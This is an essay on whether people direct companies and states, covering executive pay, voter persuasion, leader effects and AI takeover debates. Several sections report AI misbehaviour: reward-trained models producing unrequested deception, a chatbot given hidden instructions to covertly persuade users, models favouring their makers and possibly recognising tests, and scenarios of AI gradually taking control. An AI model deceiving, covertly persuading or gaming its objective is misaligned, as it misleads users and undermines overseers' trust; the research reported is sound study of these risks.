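The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued in *Pay without Performance* (2004) that chief executives largely set their own pay. The board is legally supposed to negotiate with the chief executive on the company's behalf, but she often influences who joins the board, directors want to keep their seats, and few of them lose much if the company overpays her. Bebchuk and Fried thought that fear of outrage was the main limit on pay, and that it led boards to prefer forms of pay that outsiders find hard to value.

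Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had tested a similar idea in 2001 by examining whether chief executives are paid for luck. An oil company's profits rise with the world price of oil, which its chief executive does not control. They found that her pay rises too. In the standard model this is a mistake. Suppose three quarters of the variance in output comes from the oil price, which everyone can look up. A board that subtracted the effect of oil before paying her would reduce s² from 1 to 0.25. The best share would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, she would work harder, and the amount to divide would also rise from 0.5 to 0.8. A board that pays her for luck is either making her carry risk for no purpose or giving her money disguised as an incentive.

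Pay for luck also has more favourable explanations. When oil prices are high, rival companies may offer oil executives more, and a board has to match them. The board may also want its chief executive to respond to high prices by drilling more. Bertrand and Mullainathan's more telling result is that companies with a large shareholder on the board paid their chief executives less for luck, as one would expect if executives take what nobody stops them taking.

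High pay does not seem to buy good results either. *Performance for pay?* compares chief executives' pay with that of others in companies of similar size and industry. It reports that shares in the companies in the top tenth for pay did about 9% worse than expected over the next three years. This is hard to reconcile with the view that high pay simply reflects high ability. It is consistent with capture, but also with boards paying too much after temporary success.

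Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier offered the best-known defence of high pay in 2008. If the ablest available manager would make a company 0.1% more valuable than the next best would, the difference is worth $1 million to a $1 billion company and $100 million to a $100 billion company. The largest companies will therefore outbid the others for slightly better managers, and when companies in general grow, pay rises everywhere, even if every board bargains hard. Gabaix and Landier argued that the growth of large companies could account for the rise in American executive pay since 1980.

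Competition for managers explains the amount of pay better than its form. It can raise a manager's pay without giving a board any reason to reward her for the price of oil. Both accounts may be right about different parts of her pay, with competition setting a range and a compliant board choosing the top of it. I find the evidence on pay for luck less persuasive than I otherwise might because, as some economists would say, it cannot cleanly separate the two accounts.

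A chief executive's capture of her own pay plan would be bad for shareholders, but it would count against the claim that the company directs her, because she would be a human getting what she wants from an organisation. Her influence may not extend beyond her pay, however. She still needs the company to be profitable to pay her, and if she takes her pay in shares, she has more reason than before to raise the share price, so she could still close the laboratory.

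### Who writes the pay plan

A committee of the board usually drafts the CEO's pay plan. Its members receive fees and some prestige, which they keep by being re-elected. Shareholders can vote them out but seldom do. At the meeting where shareholders approved Musk's award, about 35% of votes cast opposed the director Ira Ehrenpreis, but he won another three-year term. Shareholders also backed a proposal to elect every director annually, which would make such protests harder to ignore.

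The committee hires consultants, who want the company to hire them again. They typically show the committee what comparable companies pay. Suppose each of ten boards considers its own chief executive a little better than average and every year offers 5% more than the previous year's median. Because all ten make the same defensible choice, pay doubles in about fourteen years, although no director decided that it should.

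Tax law also shapes the pay plan. In 1993 the United States Congress stopped public companies from deducting more than $1 million a year of a top executive's pay from their taxable profits, but it made an exception for pay that depended on performance. Stock options could qualify, so boards had a reason to grant them. Legislators had wanted to restrain pay, but they helped to change its form instead. Congress abolished the exception in 2017.

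Analysts' opinions move the share price, and Jensen, Murphy and Wruck describe how executives manage earnings to meet or beat analysts' forecasts. Executives told Graham and colleagues that investment banks can judge an analyst by how closely she predicts reported earnings. A smooth series of profits is easier to predict, which helps both the analyst and the executive who wants to match her forecast, but it may be worth very little to anyone else.

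Fund managers cast many of the votes at shareholder meetings. They commonly earn a percentage of the money they manage, so they earn more when savers invest more with them. The chain of incentives reaches a human purpose with the savers, who are mostly putting money aside for retirement and aren't paid to want that.

Suppose a company is considering closing a laboratory. A 35-year-old saver who wants her money in thirty years would probably prefer to keep it open if it will be valuable in ten, but she has never heard of it. The fund manager compares himself with his rivals every year, the analyst forecasts the next quarter, and the chief executive's shares vest in March. Each of them serves her to some extent, but their shorter time frames leave little room for her willingness to wait. People designed every part of this arrangement, but none of them compared what she would gain from keeping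 the laboratory with what she would gain from closing it.

Her interest can still influence the company if someone organises the shareholders. Those in Flammer and Bansal's study did organise, and investment in research rose. They also have to agree on what they want. At Tesla, only about 9% of votes cast supported a proposal for the company to study whether executive pay could include sustainability targets. Shareholders there had the means to change the reward but chose not to use it.

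### When the manager is an AI system

An AI manager needs no salary. Whoever installs it can give it an objective directly, whereas a board has to pay a human manager to pursue one. In the standard model, the AI's risk aversion, r, is zero because it has no income at risk, so the best incentive strength, b, is 1. The board can therefore set the strongest possible incentive without paying anyone to bear risk.

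That also removes the room human executives have had to use their own judgement. The chief executive in the example would keep the laboratory unless closing it earned her more than $150,000, whereas an AI system whose only objective was market value would close it if that raised market value by one dollar. Holmström and Milgrom's problem of unmeasured tasks would also get worse, because such a system would have no conscience or curiosity to make it work on safety when safety did not count towards its objective.

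But a board could give an AI system a broader objective. Pay plans tend to rely on share prices and profits because a committee must be able to verify the targets and a court must be able to enforce them. A board could tell an AI system in ordinary language to run the company profitably, keep its workers safe and protect long-term research. If the system understood and followed these instructions, the board would have directed its manager better than it could with any bonus.

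Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them, and a system may learn to do what scores well instead of what its developers meant, much as an executive might skip maintenance to meet a quarterly target. If such a system ran a company, the board would have to notice the difference, perhaps using figures that the system itself had prepared.

Some pressures on executives would not affect an AI manager, which has no shares to sell in the quarter they vest and no career to protect after a missed target. Others would remain because they come from the company's need for money. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 86.3% of executives at public companies agreed that they met earnings targets to build credibility with the capital market, the most common reason given. An AI manager that had to raise money from the same investors would have the same reason to cut research to meet its targets,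 whoever had written its instructions.

If an AI system replaced the chief executive, the committee, the consultants and the fund managers would remain, but they would decide on the system's objective instead of a pay plan. The firm that supplied the system would join them, with its own interest in sales. The chief executive could have kept the laboratory by giving up $200,000. Without that person, the laboratory would survive only if someone on the board knew about it and thought to ask.

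## Elections and whether voters steer the state or are steered by it

A board can write a chief executive's reward into a contract, but a government cannot make such a contract with voters, because the ballot is secret and someone who accepts a benefit can still vote for the opposition. Governments do decide who receives benefits, though, and can time and advertise them to their own advantage. According to the argument that people direct organisations in name only, voters are like the chief executive with her laboratory, because they choose freely but someone else has arranged the rewards that make their choice predictable.

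If voters steer the state, policy should change when they want something different. The state could also, or instead, steer voters, in which case changes in benefits or messages should change what they want.

### Who would be doing the steering

Suppose a governing party raises pensions by $50 a month just before an election, and grateful pensioners vote for it. The party has used public money to influence them, but it is misleading to say that "the state" has steered them. The opposition, which sits in the same legislature, loses by it. The officials who pay out the pensions keep their jobs whoever wins, and may care more about their ministry's budget. At the next election, a rival party can compete for the same voters by promising $60.

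The argument doesn't require any party to scheme. If parties that neglect pensioners lose elections, the parties in office will be those that court pensioners, just as the surviving firms in Alchian's account are those that made a profit. Every government will then protect pensions, whatever its ministers believe. But pensioners' votes keep the policy in place, so this looks more like voters steering the state. The state would be steering voters if pensioners wanted the policy only because the government had persuaded them to want it.

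### Cash transfers in Uruguay

*Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2009) measured how much a benefit changes people's opinion of the government that pays it. In 2005, after a severe economic crisis, the centre-left Frente Amplio coalition took power in Uruguay for the first time and set up a temporary programme that paid the poorest households about $70 a month. This was more than half the average applicant household's reported income. Nearly a tenth of the country's households received the payment.

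Under the programme, researchers predicted each applicant's income from details such as schooling, housing and possessions, and the government paid only households whose score fell below a threshold. Applicants could not have tailored their answers to the formula, because nobody wrote it until months after their interviews. Households just below the threshold therefore differed little from those just above it, except that they got the money. Comparing these two groups shows the money's effect better than comparing all recipients with everyone else, because poor people may have favoured a left-wing government anyway.

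About eighteen months after the programme began, interviewers asked people in 1,942 households near the threshold whether the government was better than the previous one, worse or the same. If "the same" counts as half, support was around 91% among eligible households and 77% among the rest. Manacorda and colleagues estimated the effect at 11 to 14 percentage points, depending on the method, and at 11 to 13 in the version published in 2011. An effect of 8 to 12 points remained a few months after the programme ended. By then, households on both sides of the threshold were equally likely to receive cash from the successor programme, although only the former recipients already had the new programme's food card.

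This may be bought loyalty, with people repaying a gift out of gratitude. It may also reflect what the payment taught them. The Frente Amplio had campaigned on redistribution, and a family that received the money had good reason to conclude that the coalition would look after people like them. Manacorda and colleagues show that a model of rational but poorly informed voters can account for the size and persistence of the effect, though they accept that gratitude probably mattered too and that they cannot fully separate the two explanations. The model depends on voters being poorly informed, since a voter who already knew the government's priorities would learn little more from her own payment.

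On either reading, the payments had a limited effect on the electorate. Most households that narrowly missed out on them also preferred the new government. If every recipient had reacted like those near the threshold and voted accordingly, the programme would have moved the national vote by little more than one percentage point. That could decide a close election, but it falls far short of giving a government control over election results.

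### Whose preferences become policy

Evidence on whether voters influence policy comes mainly from the United States. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to national policy and checked whether each change happened within four years. They compared the outcomes with the preferences of middle-income Americans, affluent Americans and major interest groups. When they considered all three together, the influence of middle-income Americans almost disappeared. Bashir (2015), in a critique of the study, quotes their conclusion that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

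Because the finding is about "independent" influence, it rests on the questions that divided middle-income and affluent Americans. When both groups want the same thing, the outcome cannot show which of them the government was listening to. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) reanalysed the data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten questions. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often than the middle did. This result makes the rich look less dominant, but counting majorities ignores how large each majority is. If 51% of one group and 90% of the other favour a tax cut, the two groups count as agreeing, despite the large gap in support.

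Frequent agreement does not prove that ordinary voters direct policy either. If a government does what they want only because the rich want it too, voters get their way but direct the state only nominally. But if the rich have the deciding influence, people are still directing the state, so Gilens and Page offer little support for the idea that the state has goals of its own. Their finding that many changes failed even with large majorities behind them is better evidence that the state resists direction, though the framers of the American constitution deliberately made change difficult.

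### Punishing governments for bad luck

Voters can direct a government by rewarding and punishing it only if they respond to things it controls. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that voters often do not. Their best-known example is the fatal shark attacks off New Jersey in the summer of 1916, which they estimated lowered President Woodrow Wilson's vote share by about three percentage points in the state's beach counties that November.

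Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) examined fatal shark attacks and presidential elections across more than a century of American history and found no systematic effect on the vote. They also found that the 1916 result depended on debatable choices about which places to compare. Achen and Bartels defended their estimate, but one election in a few counties is weak evidence about voters in general. Research on natural disasters, which Manacorda and colleagues cite, also finds that voters punish incumbents, although governments can at least prepare for floods.

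If voters do respond to luck, they are making the same mistake as a board that pays an oil executive more when the price of oil rises. A government that may lose office because of the weather has less reason to govern well. But this does not give the government control over voters, because it cannot control the weather. It can choose when to spend, though, and spending tends to rise before elections. Voters who failed to recognize why would be easier to manage.

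### What a conversation with a chatbot can do

AI lets campaigns hold conversations with voters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on nearly 77,000 British adults using 19 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers told each model which side to argue on one of 707 political issues, then compared the opinions of people who had a persuasive conversation with those of people who had not. The conversations shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Where the researchers followed up a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

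Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked better, raising the effect from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6. It also made the models less accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of claims rated accurate in fact-checking fell from 78% to 62% with this instruction, compared with 81% for all claims in the study. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 for those who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

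The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The most persuasive settings produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and a model that has to make that many may run out of accurate ones.

People usually have firmer views about presidential candidates. Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science in Poland, the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. These effects were about four times as large as those of traditional advertising in the previous two elections. In similar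 experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opponents by up to 10 points, and about one participant in ten switched their stated vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025).

Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect on American voters lasted a month. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims in every country studied, despite instructions to stay factual.

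Chatbots have since become very good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. But all the participants had agreed to join a study and discuss whatever the researchers chose.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

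Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

The hidden version had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mention the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Those who did receive its arguments still changed their views far less than people in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is a weak argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

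The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. If it faded as much as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured, about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would remain after a month, still around four times the hidden effect. A company could also train a model to persuade, which might work better than the restrained instructions in this study. But the company would still have to get people talking about politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

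### Training a model to win votes

A campaign can also use AI to write its speeches and posts, then train the AI on whatever wins support. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The title alludes to a Scott Alexander essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off. The procedure for elections was as follows.

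1. The model read a real congressional candidate's biography and wrote competing campaign statements.
2. Another AI system, playing 20 voters with different personalities, commented on the statements and chose between them.
3. El and Zou trained the model to produce statements like the one most voters preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the voters' comments.
4. The trained model competed against the original on candidates it had not seen in training.
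5. A further AI system checked the statements for disinformation and populist rhetoric.

They did the same for sales, using product descriptions, and for social media, using news articles. These are the results for the second method.

| Task | Model | Wins against the original | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
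| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Every trained model won more often than it lost, though Qwen barely did so in sales. Deception increased in five cases out of six, despite instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou give more dramatic figures in their summary, such as a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation. But the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen, trained with a different method. The 22.3% is a relative increase, from 5.7% of statements to 7.0%.

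El and Zou also simulated the voters. They tested only Llama's product descriptions on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. It is unknown whether real voters would favor the same campaign statements.

Still, the experiment shows how a reward can produce deception that nobody asked for. The training rewarded winning but not honesty, much like the profit bonus that draws a chief executive's effort away from safety. A campaign manager could penalise false statements during training, but she might hesitate if her rivals did not do the same.

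### What chatbots say about their makers

A chatbot's maker has an interest in how voters and legislators see the company. To test whether models were more lenient toward their own makers, Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven AI companies about 206 negative news stories concerning those companies. A model might be lenient toward its maker because it is lenient toward every company, or because its maker's scandals are mild, so Finke and Casper adjusted for how each model treated other companies and how other companies' models treated the same story.

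On Finke and Casper's scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 means a model is entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no evidence of favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. A DeepSeek model, given an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data, responded that this was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more.

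The companies may have intended this partiality, or it may be a side effect of training on, for instance, documents by employees who think well of their employer. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model developed the goal of protecting its maker on its own, but their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least partial. This may be progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

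Finke and Casper measured what the models wrote and did not test whether it changed anyone's mind. The bias was too subtle for a user to notice in ordinary conversation. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could catch covert persuasion by auditing chatbots' answers. Finke and Casper showed that such an audit can work, but they needed thousands of answers to find the bias.

### From persuasion to control

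Experiments can show how much a chatbot persuades the people who talk to it, but its effect on an election also depends on how many voters talk to it and how much of the effect lasts until they vote. Suppose a chatbot shifts the votes of those it talks to by 21 points, as in the open conversation about basic income, and 40% of that shift lasts until polling day. If it reaches 5% of voters, it moves the result by about 0.4 points. The effect would probably be smaller for a presidential candidate.

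Reaching people is expensive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading a voter with AI would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting the voter's attention, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest, and traditional methods were much easier to scale up at the time.

Opponents can use the same tools. If a rival's equally persuasive chatbot reaches 4% of voters, the net shift in the example falls from 0.4 points to less than 0.1. Hackenburg and colleagues give some reason to expect such competition. They trained a small, freely available model to choose its most persuasive replies, which made it about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Money and access to better training could still give one side an advantage. And even when two campaigns cancel each other out in votes, voters may end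 up worse informed because of the false claims from both.

A small net shift can decide a close election, but only because the other voters are split almost evenly. Controlling an electorate would mean getting it to elect a candidate it would otherwise have rejected by a wide margin, and none of these experiments comes close to showing that.

Competition protects voters less when everyone who supplies their information wants the same thing. A voter who distrusts what one company's chatbot says about that company can ask a competitor's chatbot. But the competitor may have the same interest as the first company when the question is whether to regulate AI companies. A government that dictated what every chatbot in the country could say would also face no competition, but it would need that power over the companies before it could use their chatbots to influence voters.

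## The case that humans remain the engine of institutions

Pay influences chief executives and chatbots can sway voters, but the executives and voters still make the decisions. Those who expect people to keep directing organisations start from the fact that organisations depend on such human decisions. Suppose a company that owns a hospital wants to close the maternity ward because the ward loses money.

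If a hospital company decided to close a maternity ward, people would have to do the work. Managers would plan the closure, doctors would move the patients, and someone would have to decide what to do if a woman arrived in labour on the last day. People also make the rules that determine whether closing the ward pays. The board can change the managers' bonuses, and a legislature can require hospitals to offer maternity care or pay them more for it. People can also resist the closure. Midwives can strike, the manager in charge can resign, patients can sue, the owners can dissolve the company, and voters can vote out a government that allowed it.

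These powers are stronger together. If the board won't change the rules, the staff can refuse to carry them out. If the staff are afraid of losing their jobs, patients and voters can still object, because they don't work for the hospital. A company that went on doing what nearly everyone opposed would have to overcome its workers, its owners, the courts and the electorate.

If particular people determine what organisations do, replacing the leader should often change the organisation. Economists have tested this in several ways.

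### Does it matter who runs a company?

In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed about 500 senior managers who each worked for at least two large American companies between 1969 and 1999. After accounting for what was typical of each company and year, they looked for habits that managers took with them. Managers who bought more companies than expected at one company tended to do the same at the next. The companies in the study made about 0.7 acquisitions a year on average. A manager at the 75th percentile raised that figure by 0.44, and one at the 25th percentile lowered it by 0.49.

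A board that already planned to buy its rivals might hire a manager known for takeovers, so she may not be the cause of the takeovers that follow. Bertrand and Schoar checked for this by pretending that each manager had joined her second company three years early, and they found almost no change in policy before she really arrived. The board might still have waited for her before carrying out its plan, but in that case the human directors chose the company's course.

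*Revisiting managerial “style”* (Jarosiewicz and Ross, 2023) gives a better reason for doubt. Jarosiewicz and Ross repeated the study and got generally weaker results. When they randomly reassigned managers in the data to companies where those managers had never worked, the results were about as strong as with the managers' real careers. The apparent habits may therefore come largely from the statistical method.

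Other researchers have estimated how much of the variation in companies' profits is associated with who the chief executive is, after removing the effects of the year, the industry and the company. Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that such studies count the effects of chance as effects of the chief executive. When he replaced the real profits with random numbers, the usual method still attributed 13.3% of the variation to chief executives, compared with 17.7% for real profits.

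Luck produces such a large figure because chief executives do not serve for long. If two of them run a company for three years each, their average results will differ by chance, and the method attributes that difference to them. The size of this error is predictable. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise with 20,348 annual results from 1,399 companies and 3,627 chief executives. Estimating an average for each chief executive, rather than one for each company, adds 2,228 averages. With random data, each added average accounts for about one part in 20,348 of the variation, so together they should account for 10.9%, close to the 11.0% that Quigley and Graffin found.

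Quigley and Graffin argue that a standard correction for the number of averages removes this error, and that a multilevel model, which groups chief executives by company and companies by industry, avoids it.

| Method | Variation attributed to chief executives, real profits | Variation attributed to chief executives, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's original analysis | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, same method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
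| Quigley and Graffin, with the correction | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of chief executives is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method is used. The random numbers in the table are independent from year to year, but luck can persist for several years. If the price of oil stays high for four years, whoever happens to be running an oil company then will look talented.

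Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed a test that accounts for luck that persists over time. They shuffled the order in which an organisation's leaders served but kept the length of each leader's term. If leaders matter, the organisation's results should fit the real terms better than the shuffled ones. They found little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' performance. The same test clearly detected the influence of sports coaches, so it can detect a large effect.

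Companies suffer when they lose their chief executive for a while. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records to 12,753 Danish companies. When a chief executive spent ten days in hospital, the company's operating profitability fell by half a percentage point, a relative drop of 5.8%, and investment fell too. The effect was about half as large for other senior managers. The result held for illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, which makes it less likely that trouble at work caused the hospital stays.

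These findings are compatible if a company needs a chief executive but many people could do the job about equally well. Similarly, a bus stops when its driver falls ill, but it follows the same route whoever drives it. The Danish evidence therefore better supports the claim that people supply the work and judgement than the claim that they choose the direction. The type of company may also matter, since Bennedsen and colleagues found large effects in family firms and firms without boards, where one person has more power.

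Profit is also an imperfect measure of direction. A chief executive who moved a company from cigarettes to medicines and earned the same return would have changed it completely, but a study of profits would find no effect. Some executives also seem to keep their jobs while serving the company badly. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth studied how share prices react when chief executives die, and concluded that chief executives matter but that many reduce shareholder value. There would probably be fewer such executives if companies reliably steered their leaders towards profit.

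### When national leaders die

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from natural causes or accidents. They left out assassinations, because conditions in the country might have provoked them. After these deaths, economic growth changed more than it usually did in the same country. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, enough to make the economy 16% larger after a decade.

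The effect appeared in autocracies, especially where the ruler faced few constraints, but not in democracies. Berry and Fowler also found that national leaders matter more in autocracies. However, they cite work by William Easterly and Steven Pennings in which leaders accounted for at least as much of the variation in democracies as in autocracies. Jones and Olken also studied only 57 deaths, so they could have missed a modest effect in democracies.

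People may still direct a democracy even if its leaders have no effect on growth. Suppose a prime minister dies and her successor keeps the same policies. He may have kept them because voters and legislators would have punished him for changing them, in which case people are directing the state collectively. Or he may have signed whatever officials drafted. Growth figures would look the same in both cases. They also leave out much of what governments do, since a new leader could rewrite the criminal law without visibly affecting the economy.

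The evidence from autocracies is clearer. A state can have ministries, laws and an army and still change course because its leader has died, so a large organisation does not inevitably reduce its leader to a figurehead. But this gives little reason to hope that people in general will keep directing institutions, because leaders had the most influence where others could least restrain them.

### How long companies last

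People can end a company as well as lead it. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales under its own name, and found that about half of any group of companies disappear within a decade. At that rate, of 800 companies, roughly 400 would remain after ten years and 100 after thirty. Age made little difference, so a company that had survived for forty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had survived for ten.

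This counts against the idea that a successful company keeps accumulating power until nobody can stop it. If that were usual, older companies should be much safer than younger ones. But most of these companies did not fail. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for 8%. After a merger, the factories, the staff and the pursuit of profit generally continue under another name. Directors and shareholders usually have to approve the deal, so people do decide to end the company, though they seldom decide to stop its activities.

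High mortality among firms may even make it harder for them to stop pursuing profit. In Alchian's account, firms come to look profit-seeking because the others disappear. A chief executive who knows that half of her competitors will be gone in ten years has reason to worry about putting anything else first.

### An argument that would condemn companies too

Companies also feature in a wider dispute about whether AI could take control from humanity. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, objects in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the usual argument for this danger "proves too much". ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future.) She restates the argument with corporations in place of AI systems, roughly as follows.

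1. Companies pursue goals, because organisations that pursue goals are useful.
2. Their goals differ from people's, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the right ones.
3. Companies are more capable than individual people, so they will gather power and resources until they control the future.

Companies do cause harm, but few people expect them to destroy humanity, so Grace infers that the original argument about AI is missing something. Companies might be safe because they consist of people, or because they are not clever or coherent enough to take over. But then its proponents have to show that AI systems differ from companies in these respects. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could be confident that it will happen.

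Her opponents can point to large differences. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of the dangers of AI, compares companies with a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any person. A company outperforms individuals at work it can divide among many people, so Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little more than find its best player. Similarly, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against a team of players from around the world.

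Adding people helps less with such tasks than one might expect. Suppose a company asks its employees for strategies and adopts the best. If the quality of their suggestions follows a bell curve, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a thousand only about 3.2. Someone also has to recognise the best suggestion. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, gives the example of Einstein's theory of general relativity, which ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent. A company also cannot think faster than the people in it, whereas an AI system might think much faster and run many copies of itself.

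The people in a company limit what it will do as well as what it can do. In Yudkowsky's example, a company might benefit from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the employees who arranged it would risk prison for only part of the gain. An executive may pass up a profit because she fears being sued. Employees would also resist a plan that harmed everyone, themselves included. They have resisted less reliably when the harm fell on other people, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in the case of tobacco companies.

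This answer to Grace saves the argument about AI only by conceding that humans have kept companies within bounds. It therefore supports the view that people are still the engine of institutions. But it also means that we can learn little about companies made of software from the record of companies made of people. Arbital warns against citing companies as evidence that a superintelligence would be harmless.

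Governments have a worse record than corporations. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that governments are the most powerful human organisations and that they have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them. Some have also seized great power and brought disaster on their people, though none has ever ruled everyone. People staffed all of these governments, so human staff do not guarantee restraint, though they sometimes provide it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

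### Would people let it happen?

People who are losing control of their institutions may notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises forecasts of gradual decline for leaving this out. He mainly criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Both describe positive feedback, in which each change encourages more of the same. For example, companies replace workers with AI, which leaves the remaining workers less able to resist. Jedlička thinks they neglect negative feedback, in which a change provokes a response that slows it. Workers who lose their jobs might elect a government that restricts AI, and companies would then replace fewer workers.

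Jedlička gives several examples of resistance to new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI, and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use it. He adds that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers.

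These cases show that people resist, but not that resistance usually succeeds. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The writers did better, but the studios still needed them, while the Luddites' employers needed them less and less.

Revolts are also hard to predict. Jedlička cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who explained this by supposing that each person joins a protest once enough others have. For example, 100 employees might object to their company's use of AI. One will walk out regardless, another once one person has left, another once two have left, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. All of them would walk out. But if the second employee waited for two people instead of one, only the first would leave. A survey of the staff would find almost the same opinions in both cases, so a quiet workforce or electorate is weak evidence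 that people will stay quiet.

Jedlička calls the largest possible reaction a *social singularity*. In a technological singularity, AI development crosses a threshold that transforms the world. A social singularity may come first, when people expect that threshold and society's behaviour changes so sharply that it redirects how people develop, use or govern AI. A prediction that AI will take over could therefore help prevent the takeover. A rumour that a bank will fail can also change the outcome, by causing a run that makes the bank fail.

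The concept is hard to test because Jedlička allows that an upheaval might stop AI, cause a revolution, or strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His criticism of the forecasts is more convincing than the concept, because a forecast in which nobody reacts to losing influence should include a reason for their inaction. He adds that countries with different institutions will adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

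*Gradual Disempowerment* does offer an explanation, though Jedlička finds it too brief. It assumes that security forces equipped with AI would prevent a revolution. A revolt is therefore more likely to succeed while governments still need soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If people wait until life becomes intolerable, the government may no longer need those soldiers.

### Supplying the power and choosing the direction

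The need for human cooperation can prevent an organisation from doing what its people will not tolerate, yet leave it free to do many things that none of them would have chosen. The rowers in a galley supply all its power and can stop the ship if they all stop rowing, but the captain still chooses among the ports to which they are willing to row.

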